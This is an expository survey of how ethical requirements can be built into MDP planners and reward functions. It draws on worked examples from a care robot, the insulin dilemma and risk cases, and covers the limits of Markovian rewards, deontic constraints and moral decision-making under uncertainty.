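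Svegliato and colleagues separate the task from the ethics, but the ethics still depends on what the task model represents. Their car can slow down for pedestrians only because the task model distinguishes light from heavy pedestrian traffic. A planner that only minimized travel time would not need this distinction, so whoever writes the task model has to anticipate what the ethical context will require. They give the example of a car whose ethical framework considers pedestrians but not wildlife, and recommend stating this in the owner's manual. They also ask developers to consult the people affected throughout the design. Some researchers now use language models to generate the rules, but someone still has to decide whether the rules are right.

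The proofs hold whether or not these inputs are morally correct. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say they assume the moral rewards are given. If a designer labelled the act of throwing garbage at people as praiseworthy and left out the norm against it, the algorithm would still find a weight for the resulting moral rewards, and every optimal policy would count as ethical.

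## Can every ethical view be written as a reward?

Adding a moral reward to a task reward makes sense only if the moral view can be written as a reward. Philosophers have debated a similar idea since at least the 1990s, and computer scientists later proved theorems about it. A designer can nearly always find a reward that ranks the right policy first, but often can't find one that also ranks the other policies correctly, even for a view as ordinary as "safety first".

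### Turning duties into values

Consequentialist moral theories, such as utilitarianism, hold that people should bring about the most good. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, defines "consequentialising" as showing that a seemingly non-consequentialist theory is consequentialist. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying. A consequentialiser can restate the ban as the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. An agent who maximises value on this scale never lies if she can avoid it.

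The word "own" is essential because, if every lie were equally bad no matter who told it, an agent should tell one lie to stop five other people from lying, which the original ban forbids. The value must therefore be agent-relative, meaning it depends on who acts. It must also depend on when the act occurs, or the agent should lie today to avoid telling five lies next week. Dreier (1993) argued in *Structures of normative theories* that the contrast between agent-neutral and agent-centred theories deserves more attention than the one between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories.

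A planner's reward function can easily be made agent-relative, because R(s, a) can penalise the planner's own act of lying whatever its consequences. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* links reward-based methods to consequentialism because they evaluate acts purely by their consequences. That inference is not justified if the penalty can attach to the act itself.

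Infinite disvalue is harder to write as a reward, since rewards in an MDP are finite numbers. If a designer could enter minus infinity, every policy with any chance of a lie would have the same value, whether the robot lies once in a million days or every morning. A large finite penalty would distinguish these policies, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it, so the ban on lying would no longer be absolute.

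*Going Algorithmic* presents two very broad claims for consequentialising, both in formulations from 2011. Douglas Portmore holds that any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts on acts, and Dreier states a similar thesis for every plausible moral view. Brown objects that if every moral theory could be consequentialised, consequentialism would have no content. Using a precise definition of "maximising the good", he argues that several sorts of theory cannot be consequentialised. His position does not flatly contradict theirs, since Portmore and Dreier speak only of plausible theories.

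The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three types of consequentialising, each with its own motive, and warns that many objections apply only to some of them. Planning raises the narrowest version of the question, which is whether a reward can reproduce a theory's verdicts, not whether it also explains them.

### A reward for any fixed policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe how to write a reward for any policy that picks one fixed action in each state. That action gets a reward of 0 and every other action gets −1. The policy is optimal because it earns a total of 0 and any departure from it earns less.

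The recipe works equally well for wise and foolish policies. It can produce a reward that makes it optimal for the care robot never to offer the medicine, or to offer it at every opportunity. The designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward, so the reward only encodes what the planner was supposed to work out.

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a Markovian reward. For example, no such reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. The value of a random choice is an average of the values of its options, so if the random choice is optimal, each option is too. This matters for fairness when, say, two residents of a care home have an equal claim to a robot's one free hour and the designer wants the robot to toss a coin. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same resident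 every time.

Skalse and Abate's other example is "always go in the same direction". If always turning left and always turning right are both optimal, so is turning left in some states and right in others. The same problem affects the principle of treating like cases alike. A designer might accept either of two rules for handling refusals, as long as the robot applies the same one to everybody. But if a reward makes both rules optimal, switching between them from one resident to the next is optimal too.

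### Ranking all the policies

For their main results, Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first. They reason that an algorithm in a complex environment usually can't find the best policy and returns a good but imperfect one, so the reward has to rank such policies correctly too.

The recipe above can penalize a minor failure as much as a serious one. For example, two robots might each depart from the right policy once, at the same step. One fails to say good morning, and the other fails to respond when someone falls. Both lose one point, so the reward ranks them equally.

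The stricter test may be too strict, since a reward could fail it by misranking two policies that no algorithm would ever return. For a small model that a planner solves exactly, the reward only needs to make the best policy optimal. Ethical embedding, which searches for a weight that makes the best ethical policy optimal, can therefore succeed where the theorems below rule out a correct ranking. But when a system only approximates the solution, nobody knows in advance which imperfect policies it will choose between.

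An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), treated both tests together. As Skalse and Abate report, it distinguished three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions). For each kind, Abel and colleagues found at least one task that no Markovian reward can express. They also supplied algorithms for computing rewards for tasks of these kinds. Skalse and Abate add conditions that show which tasks in some familiar families cannot be expressed this way.

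### Several objectives, one weighted sum

Many ethical views involve more than one objective, such as safety and privacy, or the well-being of each person affected. Suppose each objective has its own reward function, R₁ to Rₖ, and Jᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total reward of policy π under Rᵢ. An ethical view can then supply a rule for ranking policies by these totals.

Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward reproduces the ranking in the same MDP, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does:

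R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

A ranking that no fixed weights can produce is therefore beyond the reach of any reward, however ingenious.

The proof uses occupancies, as Svegliato and colleagues' linear program does, because the expected total of any reward is a weighted sum of occupancies. If two policies tie on every separate objective, the rule must rank them equally, and so must the single reward. The last step follows from linear algebra. If a linear function has the same value at two points whenever several other linear functions each do, it must be a weighted sum of those functions.

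Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one by the economist John Harsanyi (1955). His theorem concerns a group in which utility functions describe the preferences of each member and of the group as a whole. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. A reward with one component per person thus adds up people's welfare much as a utilitarian would. With positive weights, enough small conveniences can always outweigh one person's serious harm, a conclusion that contractualists reject.

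**Strict priority** cannot always be written as a weighted sum. Suppose the care robot must first avoid frightening anyone and only then save time. One policy never frightens anyone and saves no time. Another saves ten minutes but frightens someone with probability p. Strict priority ranks the first policy higher whenever p is above zero. If each minute saved earns one point and each fright loses w points, the weighted sum ranks the first policy higher only when wp is greater than 10. With p at 0.1, w must exceed 100, and with p at 0.001, it must exceed 10,000. Since policies can randomise, p can be as small as we like, so no single w is large enough for every p above zero.

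A rule that protects the worst-off objective ranks policies by their lowest total. Suppose one policy gives two residents totals of 10 and 0, a second gives them 0 and 10, and a third gives each of them 4. The rule prefers the third, but adding the totals with equal weights gives that policy a score of 8 and the other two a score of 10. Raising one resident's weight doesn't help, because it also raises the score of the policy that serves only that resident.

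The rule also has a weakness, because it uses expected totals. Tossing a coin to choose between the two lopsided policies gives each resident an expected total of 5, which is more than 4, even though one of them always ends up with nothing.

**Meeting a threshold.** Suppose the robot must let a resident sleep for at least six hours and should otherwise do as much cleaning as possible. Three policies give these expected results:

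| Policy | Hours of sleep | Rooms cleaned | Rank under the threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet until six hours have passed | 6 | 4 | first |
| Quiet for longer | 7 | 3 | second |
| Early start | 5 | 10 | third |

If a clean room is worth 1 point and an hour of sleep is worth w points, w must be more than 6 to rank the first policy above the early start, but less than 1 to rank it above the quieter policy. No single w meets both conditions, because the sixth hour of sleep matters far more than the seventh and a fixed weight gives every hour the same value.

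Skalse and Abate show that none of the three rules can be written as a single reward except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold or one objective always has the lowest total. The tolerance in Svegliato and colleagues' duties framework is such a threshold, so constraining the policy, as they do, can express a view that no single reward can. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2022 result by Shuwa Miura that constrained MDPs can express strictly more of the tasks that divide policies into good and bad ones than Markovian rewards can.

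### Risk and lost possibilities

Ethical views can also concern risk. We might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a concave utility function, under which each extra point adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the points earned, the safe policy has an expected utility of √5, or about 2.24, and the gamble has 0.5 × √11, or about 1.66.

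An MDP adds up rewards step by step, so the designer would need step rewards whose total equals the square root of the old total. Taking the root of each step's reward doesn't achieve this. Ignoring discounting, steps worth 9 and 16 have a total of 25, whose root is 5, but their separate roots add up to 7. Skalse and Abate prove that no other choice of step rewards works either. If two rewards rank all trajectories alike and γ is at least 0.5, their totals G₁ and G₂ satisfy

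G₁ = b G₂ + a, with b above 0

Rescaling and shifting a total in this way leaves the planner's attitude to risk unchanged. The difficulty arises because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much one has already gained, and a Markovian reward does not take past gains into account.

The theorem covers every conceivable trajectory, including ones that are impossible in a particular environment. In a tree-shaped MDP, where only one route leads to each state, a designer can transform the total freely. Skalse and Abate set this case aside because designing such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would not carry over to another one. A planner has a model of its environment, so the obstacle for planning is the number of routes. If the care robot always had three actions with two outcomes each, ten steps would produce about 60 million routes.

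Other moral requirements concern what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". An agent can meet this requirement without ever returning. A similar rule in a care home would be that residents must always be able to call for help. A robot that moves the phone out of reach breaks this rule even if nobody needs the phone that day.

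In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as a given modal task does, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Skalse and Abate consider this a serious limitation because learning agents often face unknown environments, and somebody would have to list by hand all the states from which return is possible. This is less of a problem for a planner, which can compute that list from its model. But the planner has to recompute the list whenever the model changes, or it may treat a locked door as open.

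### A promise the state does not record

A simpler limit, which needs no theorem, is that a reward can't depend on anything the state leaves out. Suppose the person in the care robot's charge is going to a friend's birthday lunch, and the robot promises not to phone during it. An hour later, the person is out, well and without medicine. The robot's eight-state model has one state for this situation, whether or not the robot made the promise. R(s, phone) is therefore the same number in both cases, so a designer can penalise phoning in that state but can't penalise it only when it breaks a promise. The policy also depends only on the state, so it is the same in both cases.

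Designers usually fix this by adding memory to the model. A yes/no fact that records whether the promise stands doubles the model from 8 states to 16, and the designer can then penalise phoning in the relevant ones. With ten separate promises, the model needs 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 states. A full table of probabilities for the robot's three actions grows from 192 entries in the 8-state model to over 201 million.

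A yes/no fact also records too little about a promise. If the robot breaks a promise, it may owe an apology, so it has to remember the breach. With three values for each promise (none, standing, or broken and not yet put right), the model has 8 × 3¹⁰ = 472,392 states. These still cover only the ten promises that the designer thought of. People can make promises in ordinary language about anything they like, so no designer can list them all in advance.

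A reward machine is a tidier way to add memory. It attaches a small automaton to the reward function, and the automaton changes state when certain events occur. The lunch promise needs only two states. Making the promise moves the machine from "free" to "bound", and the end of lunch moves it back. The designer only has to specify the distinctions that affect the reward. But the planner has to consider every combination of machine state and world state, so ten independent promises still multiply the number of states by 1,024.

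Memory also solves some of the earlier problems. If the state includes the running total, the designer can reward the square root of that total at the end of the day, which makes the robot cautious about risk. A reward still can't express strict priority or thresholds on expected totals, because Skalse and Abate's weighted-sum theorem also applies to the larger MDP. A designer could record each resident's running total and reward the smaller of the two at the end. This maximises the average of the smaller total, not the smaller of the two averages, but it may be closer to what the designer wanted in the coin-toss case.

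### One number and several kinds of reason

A reward can produce the right actions and still leave out something important about why they are right. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) base this objection on a branch of philosophy that studies the structure of norms and reasons in general. They distinguish contributory considerations, which count for or against an act, from the overall verdict.

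In a well-known example, you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. You should save the child, but the promise is still a reason to have gone to dinner, which explains why you feel you should apologise.

Knoks and Slavkovik examine two readings of a reward. The first treats a positive reward as a reason for an action and a negative reward as a reason against it. But an action often has several reasons on each side, and reasons come in different kinds that can't always be added up. The second treats a reward as a measure of how good an action is in some respect, but a single reward can cover only one respect. For example, going for a run is good for your health and physically uncomfortable, and one number can't represent both.

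Suppose a designer gives saving the child 100 points and breaking the promise −5. The total is 95, the same as for a slightly less valuable rescue that breaks no promise, so a robot cannot tell from the total whether it should apologise. The designer could record the two components separately, but would then be accepting that the total is not enough. The objection is strongest for systems that have to explain themselves or make amends. The missing detail may do no harm in a machine that only has to pick the right action.

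Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss "Cake or Death", a deliberately odd problem that Abel, MacGlashan and Littman published in 2016. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. It can bake a cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical. Baking earns 1 point if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical.

If each possibility has probability 0.5, the wrong act brings no reward and asking carries no penalty, then baking without asking has an expected reward of 0.5, killing without asking 1.5, and asking first 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Asking first is therefore best, which Abel and colleagues took as evidence that the agent can find the sensible policy.

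Knoks and Slavkovik see a strength in the example: a reward that is meant to be the true ethical utility gives words such as "right" and "wrong" a definite meaning in the model. But the model also implies that in one of its states, killing three people is the morally best act. They allow that this may be a joke or may stand for a possibility in the agent's mind. They also object that the agent asks because asking maximises the expected reward, and that maximising expected reward is not what makes a policy moral. The arithmetic supports their worry, since an agent that couldn't ask would kill. It also shows that writing a view as a reward is no evidence that the view is plausible.

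### Keeping the rewards apart

One reply to the objection is to give the agent a vector of rewards, one for each value, and never add them up. Knoks and Slavkovik regard this as an improvement because each component can represent a different kind of moral reason. Their example is the 2026 paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, in which the agent maximises the rewards in a fixed order of priority.

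They see two problems with this version. First, the order of the values never changes. A child's life matters more than a dinner promise, but in other situations a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare. Second, the agent's own task counts as one of the ethical values, called "achievement". Achievement can't rank first, but it can rank above some of the moral values, and the agent then learns to sacrifice those values for its task.

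Separating the components does not guarantee that any of them represents morality. Knoks and Slavkovik make this point about work by Noothigattu and colleagues (2019), who trained one Pac-Man policy to score points and another from demonstrations of play that avoided eating ghosts. A third component chose between them at each moment. Pac-Man could do well without eating ghosts, but the rewards inferred from the demonstrations mixed the aims of the game with the intended moral penalties. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that nothing in the set-up defines what makes an action moral.

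A vector also needs a rule for choosing between policies that are good in different respects. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priority and for constraints, and they sketch a method for any rule that varies smoothly with the totals. One such rule is a soft version of protecting the worst-off objective:

J(π) = Σᵢ Jᵢ(π) e^(−αJᵢ(π)) / Σᵢ e^(−αJᵢ(π))

The parameter α, which must be positive, controls how strongly low totals dominate. The result approaches the plain average as α approaches zero, and the minimum as α grows large. In the example with two residents, the even policy scores 4 at every α. The policy with totals of 10 and 0 scores nearly 5 when α is tiny, about 2.7 when α is 0.1, and almost 0 when α is 1. The preferred policy changes at an α of about 0.04. The designer no longer has to set weights, but still has to decide how much inequality to accept by choosing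 the value of α in the exponent.

### Obligations as constraints

Another reply is to use the reward only for the task and state the moral requirements in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a home-care robot that reminds a person to take their medication, helps them shower and makes breakfast. Its reward favours finishing quickly, but the norms are more complicated. Breakfast follows the shower on most days, medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. They consider it risky to write the balance between speed and these norms into reward numbers.

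They express the content of an obligation in a probabilistic temporal logic. A formula can require, for instance, that with probability at least 0.5 the robot eventually reaches its goal and avoids a pit on the way. Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the formula. In each state, it calculates the probability that the formula holds if the agent takes each action and then follows the current policy. It discards the actions that fall below the required probability and switches to the best remaining one if this improves the task total. It repeats this until the policy stops changing.

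The resulting policy is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, but it is only a local optimum. Changing the policy in any single state would not improve it, although changing it in several states at once might. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small MDPs, with four and six states. On the first, it found the best permitted policy for both formulas they tried. On the second, it stopped short of the best policy both times. Adding random choices helped, but for the harder formula the best setting reached the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. A household has far more than six states, so these results give little indication of how well the method would work in one.

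In the deontic logic that Makarova and Abbas use, an agent's obligations are whatever holds when it acts optimally according to some reward, so the constraint corresponds to a second, hidden reward. Earlier results show that some requirements in linear temporal logic can't be expressed as a Markovian reward, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of their probabilistic logic. If so, the hidden reward would have to depend on whole histories, possibly with unlimited memory.

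Someone would then need a criterion for which histories are good, and the natural way to state it is as a logical formula. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this is circular, because the logic derives duties from values, but here the values would come from the duties. Consequentialisers face the same difficulty when they assign negative value to lies because lying is forbidden.

The lunch promise remains a problem for this method. A formula can forbid phoning until lunch is over, but the policies in the paper choose an action from the current state alone. If the state doesn't record whether lunch is over, the robot can't behave differently before and after it ends.

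### Filtering actions by reasons

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, leave moral numbers out altogether. Their agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent can also push someone off the bridge by walking into them. It uses rules that link a morally relevant fact to a duty:

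- if a person is on the bridge, wait
- if a person is drowning, rescue them

A designer or a learning process can rank one rule above another. At each step, the agent finds the rules whose conditions hold and drops any that a higher-ranked rule overrides. It then keeps only the actions that could be the first step in carrying out the remaining duties. The ordinary policy for delivering packages chooses among those actions.

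When someone on the bridge blocks the way to a drowning person, the two duties conflict. If the agent has not ranked them, it picks one at random. If it waits, a "moral judge", who may be a human, can tell it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent then adds that rule if it was missing and ranks it above the rules it acted on. Baum and colleagues argue that this kind of criticism comes naturally to people, but they leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to later work.

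The filter partly answers Knoks and Slavkovik's objection. A specific fact, such as that a person was drowning, can justify the agent's action, whereas the only justification available for an ordinary learning agent's action is that it maximised the agent's reward. An overridden rule also remains in the system, so a designer could use it to prompt an apology.

The 2024 paper contains no experiments. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Dargasz, presents a first implementation and tests it in simulated bridge worlds. It describes the results as promising and reports limitations of the architecture. One criticism it discusses is that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

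That criticism is serious because the rule about drowning applies equally whether a rescue is nearly certain to succeed or almost hopeless. If rescue ranks above waiting, the agent may push a person off the bridge for a one per cent chance of saving another. A designer could add rules with finer conditions, such as "if a person is drowning and within reach", but many such conditions would bring back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. The rules also apply only to facts recorded in the state, so the robot can't act on its promise about lunch unless somebody has labelled it in the model.

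## How should a planner treat risk to people?

When an action might hurt somebody, an MDP planner multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This often works well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

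If a full cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has a value of 90. Jill should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other two would work better.

### What expected value assumes

Jill's calculation needs a probability for each outcome and a single scale for all of them, so that harms can be added together. Kolker and colleagues object that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which doesn't match most people's intuitions.

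The expected utility calculation also makes no distinction between exposing yourself to a danger and exposing someone else to it, as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out. Suppose one care home resident insists on taking the stairs, and another takes them because a robot sent her that way to save time. If both are equally likely to fall, the expected harm is the same, although only the first resident chose the risk.

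Expected utility does not capture the fairness of a coin toss when the outcomes are harms, either. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, notes that tossing a coin to decide which of two people is hurt has the same expected utility as choosing the victim outright, if both outcomes are equally bad.

A designer can fix some of this by describing outcomes in more detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome can include the act itself and the identity and motives of the person acting. The care home's model could then record who chose the stairs and penalise falls on a route the robot chose. The designer would still have to decide how many points to assign to consent.

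### Absolute rules and probable violations

An absolute prohibition avoids these trade-offs, but it is hard to apply to an action that might or might not break it. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) considers three ways to read such a rule.

The strictest reading forbids any action with any chance of a violation, which rules out almost every action. For example, anything you do today might break a promise you have forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid everything. Svegliato and colleagues apply this reading to forbidden states, so their planner rules out every action that could lead to one. Their car can still drive only because, in the model, it never speeds by accident.

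The most lenient reading forbids an action only when the violation is certain. Since hardly anything is certain, the rule would almost never apply.

The third reading applies the rule only when the probability of a violation exceeds a threshold of, say, 10%. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for this view. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. The rule forbids killing him if he is not endangering them on purpose, and nobody knows whether he is.

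Suppose there is a 9% chance that he is innocent, so the rule allows the shot. A second skier, on another slope, threatens ten more people and independently has a 9% chance of being innocent, so the rule allows that shot too. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, doing both is right. A planner's designer can choose between a filter that checks each action separately, which would allow both shots, and a constraint on the whole policy, which would forbid taking both.

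### Four replies and a compromise

One reply limits the prohibition to intended harm, as the doctrine of double effect does. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians, but he can know that he isn't aiming at them. Huemer doubts that people can be completely certain of their own intentions. This is less of a problem for a planner, because Lindner and colleagues' tests calculate from the model whether a harm is a means to the goal. Huemer also objects that when a person or planner deliberately harms someone who may be innocent, the intention is clear and the uncertainty is about the victim, so the three readings apply again.

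Another reply applies the threshold to the whole series of acts, so you may shoot either skier but not both. Huemer objects that this would shut down the courts. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each person a court convicts has a one in 10,000 chance of being innocent. After about 1,050 convictions, the chance that the court has punished at least one innocent person exceeds 10%, so the court would have to stop.

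If a care robot had a lifetime limit on risk, its caution would depend on how long it had been in use. It would have to become more cautious every month, and replacing it would reset the count. Similarly, if each juror applied such a limit to only the cases they had sat on, the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, not sums of people, so the threshold limits the risk to each person. On this view, both shots are permissible because neither skier has more than a 9% chance of being killed while innocent. Courts can also keep operating as long as the risk to each defendant is small.

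Huemer tests a version of this view, again with a 10% threshold, on a soldier who can end a just war in three ways. All three would save many more lives than they cost:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all non-combatants or all combatants | 10% | 50 | allowed |
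| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent people | 10% | 1,000,000 | allowed |

The rule forbids only the least harmful tactic. A defender could add a limit on total expected deaths, but that would require adding up harms across people, which the view was meant to avoid.

In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) discusses a fourth reply: ignore very small chances of breaking a duty. This removes the worry about forgotten promises but is less convincing for software that runs on many machines, because a one in a million chance per action makes at least one breach nearly certain over ten million actions.

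Huemer favours giving up absolute rules. If it would take saving 1,000 lives to justify a violation that is certain to occur, saving ten would justify a 1% chance of it. The benefit required then rises smoothly with the risk, but as with a large finite penalty for lying, a large enough benefit can justify breaking the rule.

### Hypothetical retrospection

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure that can work with different moral theories. You imagine each outcome of a choice and look back on the choice from there, using only what you knew when you made it. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) explains the procedure with Hansson's example of choosing between an apple and a coin toss that wins you a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads.

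If you tossed the coin and won, you have nothing to reproach yourself for. If you lost, you can still defend the choice, because you had a good chance of something much better than an apple. If you took the apple, you passed up that chance. Tossing the coin is therefore the better choice, and you can conclude this without working out how many apples a holiday is worth.

Hansson calls a justified reproach of this kind "negative retrospection". He avoids the word "regret" because people often regret things they could not have known were wrong. In more serious cases, he recommends looking for the probable developments that would be hardest to defend, and following each one far enough to cover everything morally relevant, including any rules broken along the way.

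In 2023, Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program for single decisions. Their 2025 paper extends it to whole policies with a multi-moral MDP, which replaces the single reward of an ordinary MDP with several ranked moral theories. Theories can share a rank when people are uncertain which one is right. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) says research on acceptable risk has neglected this uncertainty.

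Each theory has its own way of combining moral information with probabilities. The utilitarian theory uses expected utility. The theory that forbids stealing gives only a yes or no. It follows Huemer's strictest reading, under which a policy violates the theory if there is any chance of a theft.

The program then constructs an argument for each policy from each of its possible outcomes. The argument claims that the policy was right, even though it led to this outcome. An argument for policy A attacks an argument for policy B under a given theory if the answer to both of these critical questions is yes:

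1. Did B's outcome violate the theory when A's outcome did not?
2. Did B have worse prospects than A under the theory when the choice was made?

For utilitarianism, the test is whether A's outcome has higher utility than B's and whether A also had higher expected utility. Comparing expected utility ensures that bad luck alone does not count against a policy. An attack also fails if a higher-ranked theory favours B.

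A policy's non-acceptability is the sum, across the theories, of its probability of leading to an outcome whose argument is open to attack. The program chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, even in a moral dilemma, where every policy scores above zero.

When utilitarianism is the only theory, this procedure always chooses a policy with the highest expected utility. No argument can attack such a policy, because the answer to the second question is always no. Any policy with lower expected utility has an outcome worse than some outcome of the best policy, so an argument can attack it. The machine version therefore differs from maximizing expected utility only when it includes other theories.

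### The Lost Insulin

Kolker and colleagues apply the method to a dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to enter her house and take it. A delivery will arrive in two hours. Hal has a 0.6 probability of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving until the delivery is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

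If he steals the insulin, both of them live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. With each death counted as −10, the expected utilities are:

- **Steal now:** 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5
- **Wait two hours:** 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4

Hal could also wait one hour and then steal if he is still alive. The expected value of this plan is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8, only slightly better than waiting for the delivery.

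Under utilitarianism alone, stealing has a non-acceptability of 0 and waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, the probability that Hal dies. If we add the ban on stealing at the same rank, stealing scores 1 because every outcome of stealing violates the ban. Waiting still scores 0.84, so Hal should wait.

This result shows a weakness in the measure, which depends on how likely an objection is but not on how serious it is. If a thousand other people would die whenever Hal died, waiting would still score 0.84, so by this measure Hal should still wait.

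Kolker and colleagues ran their algorithm on a larger version of the insulin problem, with 20 steps of ten minutes each. Hal now has a 0.6 chance of dying at every step without insulin, so he will almost certainly die if he waits for the delivery. He has a 0.2 chance of being caught on the way to Carla's house. He can leave money for the insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step without insulin. Separate theories represent Hal's welfare and Carla's.

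| Ranking of the theories | Chosen policy | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | steal | 0.109 | 52.2 |
| Carla first | wait | 0 | 53.0 |
| Hal first | steal | 0 | 66.4 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing equal | steal | 0.237 | 70.2 |
| Hal and a ban on stealing without compensation equal, Carla lower | steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 | 77.0 |

Hal steals here even when the ban has equal rank, unlike in the two-hour version. This is probably because he usually dies or gets caught before he can take anything, so few outcomes include a theft and the ban adds little to the policy's non-acceptability.

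The researchers suggest that the score of 0.109 in the first row comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but under their definitions it appears to concern Carla. The same policy scores zero when Hal's theory ranks first, so no other policy offered him better prospects, and any remaining objection must come from Carla's theory.

They also say that compensating Carla lowers the non-acceptability. But that run also ranks her welfare below Hal's, so the drop from 0.237 to 0.147 may not be due to the compensation.

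Another version adds ordinary goals and costs. A system that managed investments ethically might give to charity until the business went bankrupt, so Kolker and colleagues set a budget and exclude policies whose expected cost exceeds it. In the insulin case, the algorithm chose the policy that was best for Carla within the budget.

The average running time on a laptop was between 52.1 and 77.0 milliseconds across all settings. However, the model has only 286 combinations of state and time, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Kolker and colleagues recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. In the experiment, the choice depended on how the theories were ranked, but the researchers did not test whether people would agree with the choice.

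### One choice or thousands

A manufacturer may install the same planner in thousands of machines, and Thoma argues that this can change how the planner should treat risk. Her "moral proxy problem" is the question of whom a machine acts for. It could act for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a driver, or for the designers and regulators who control many machines.

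Suppose a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives saved. Thoma thinks that many people would choose the first, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

Such caution is called risk aversion. If every life counts equally, a concave utility function can't explain it. The caution is about the risk itself. A planner that maximises expected value cannot take that risk into account, and Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that it is hard to write into step-by-step rewards.

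But caution seems unreasonable if a designer must choose one rule for 100 independent cases of this kind. Always going to the first accident saves 100 people, while always going to the second saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Thoma's other example is a self-driving car approaching a person who is stumbling at the side of the road. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, while changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average. Changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

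The closer the options are in the average number of lives saved, the more cases it takes before the riskier rule reliably saves more people. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue case in which the chance of saving three people is 34%, for an average of 1.02 lives. Over 100 cases, the riskier rule would still save fewer people than the safe one about 46% of the time. That chance would fall below 0.5% only after more than 30,000 cases.

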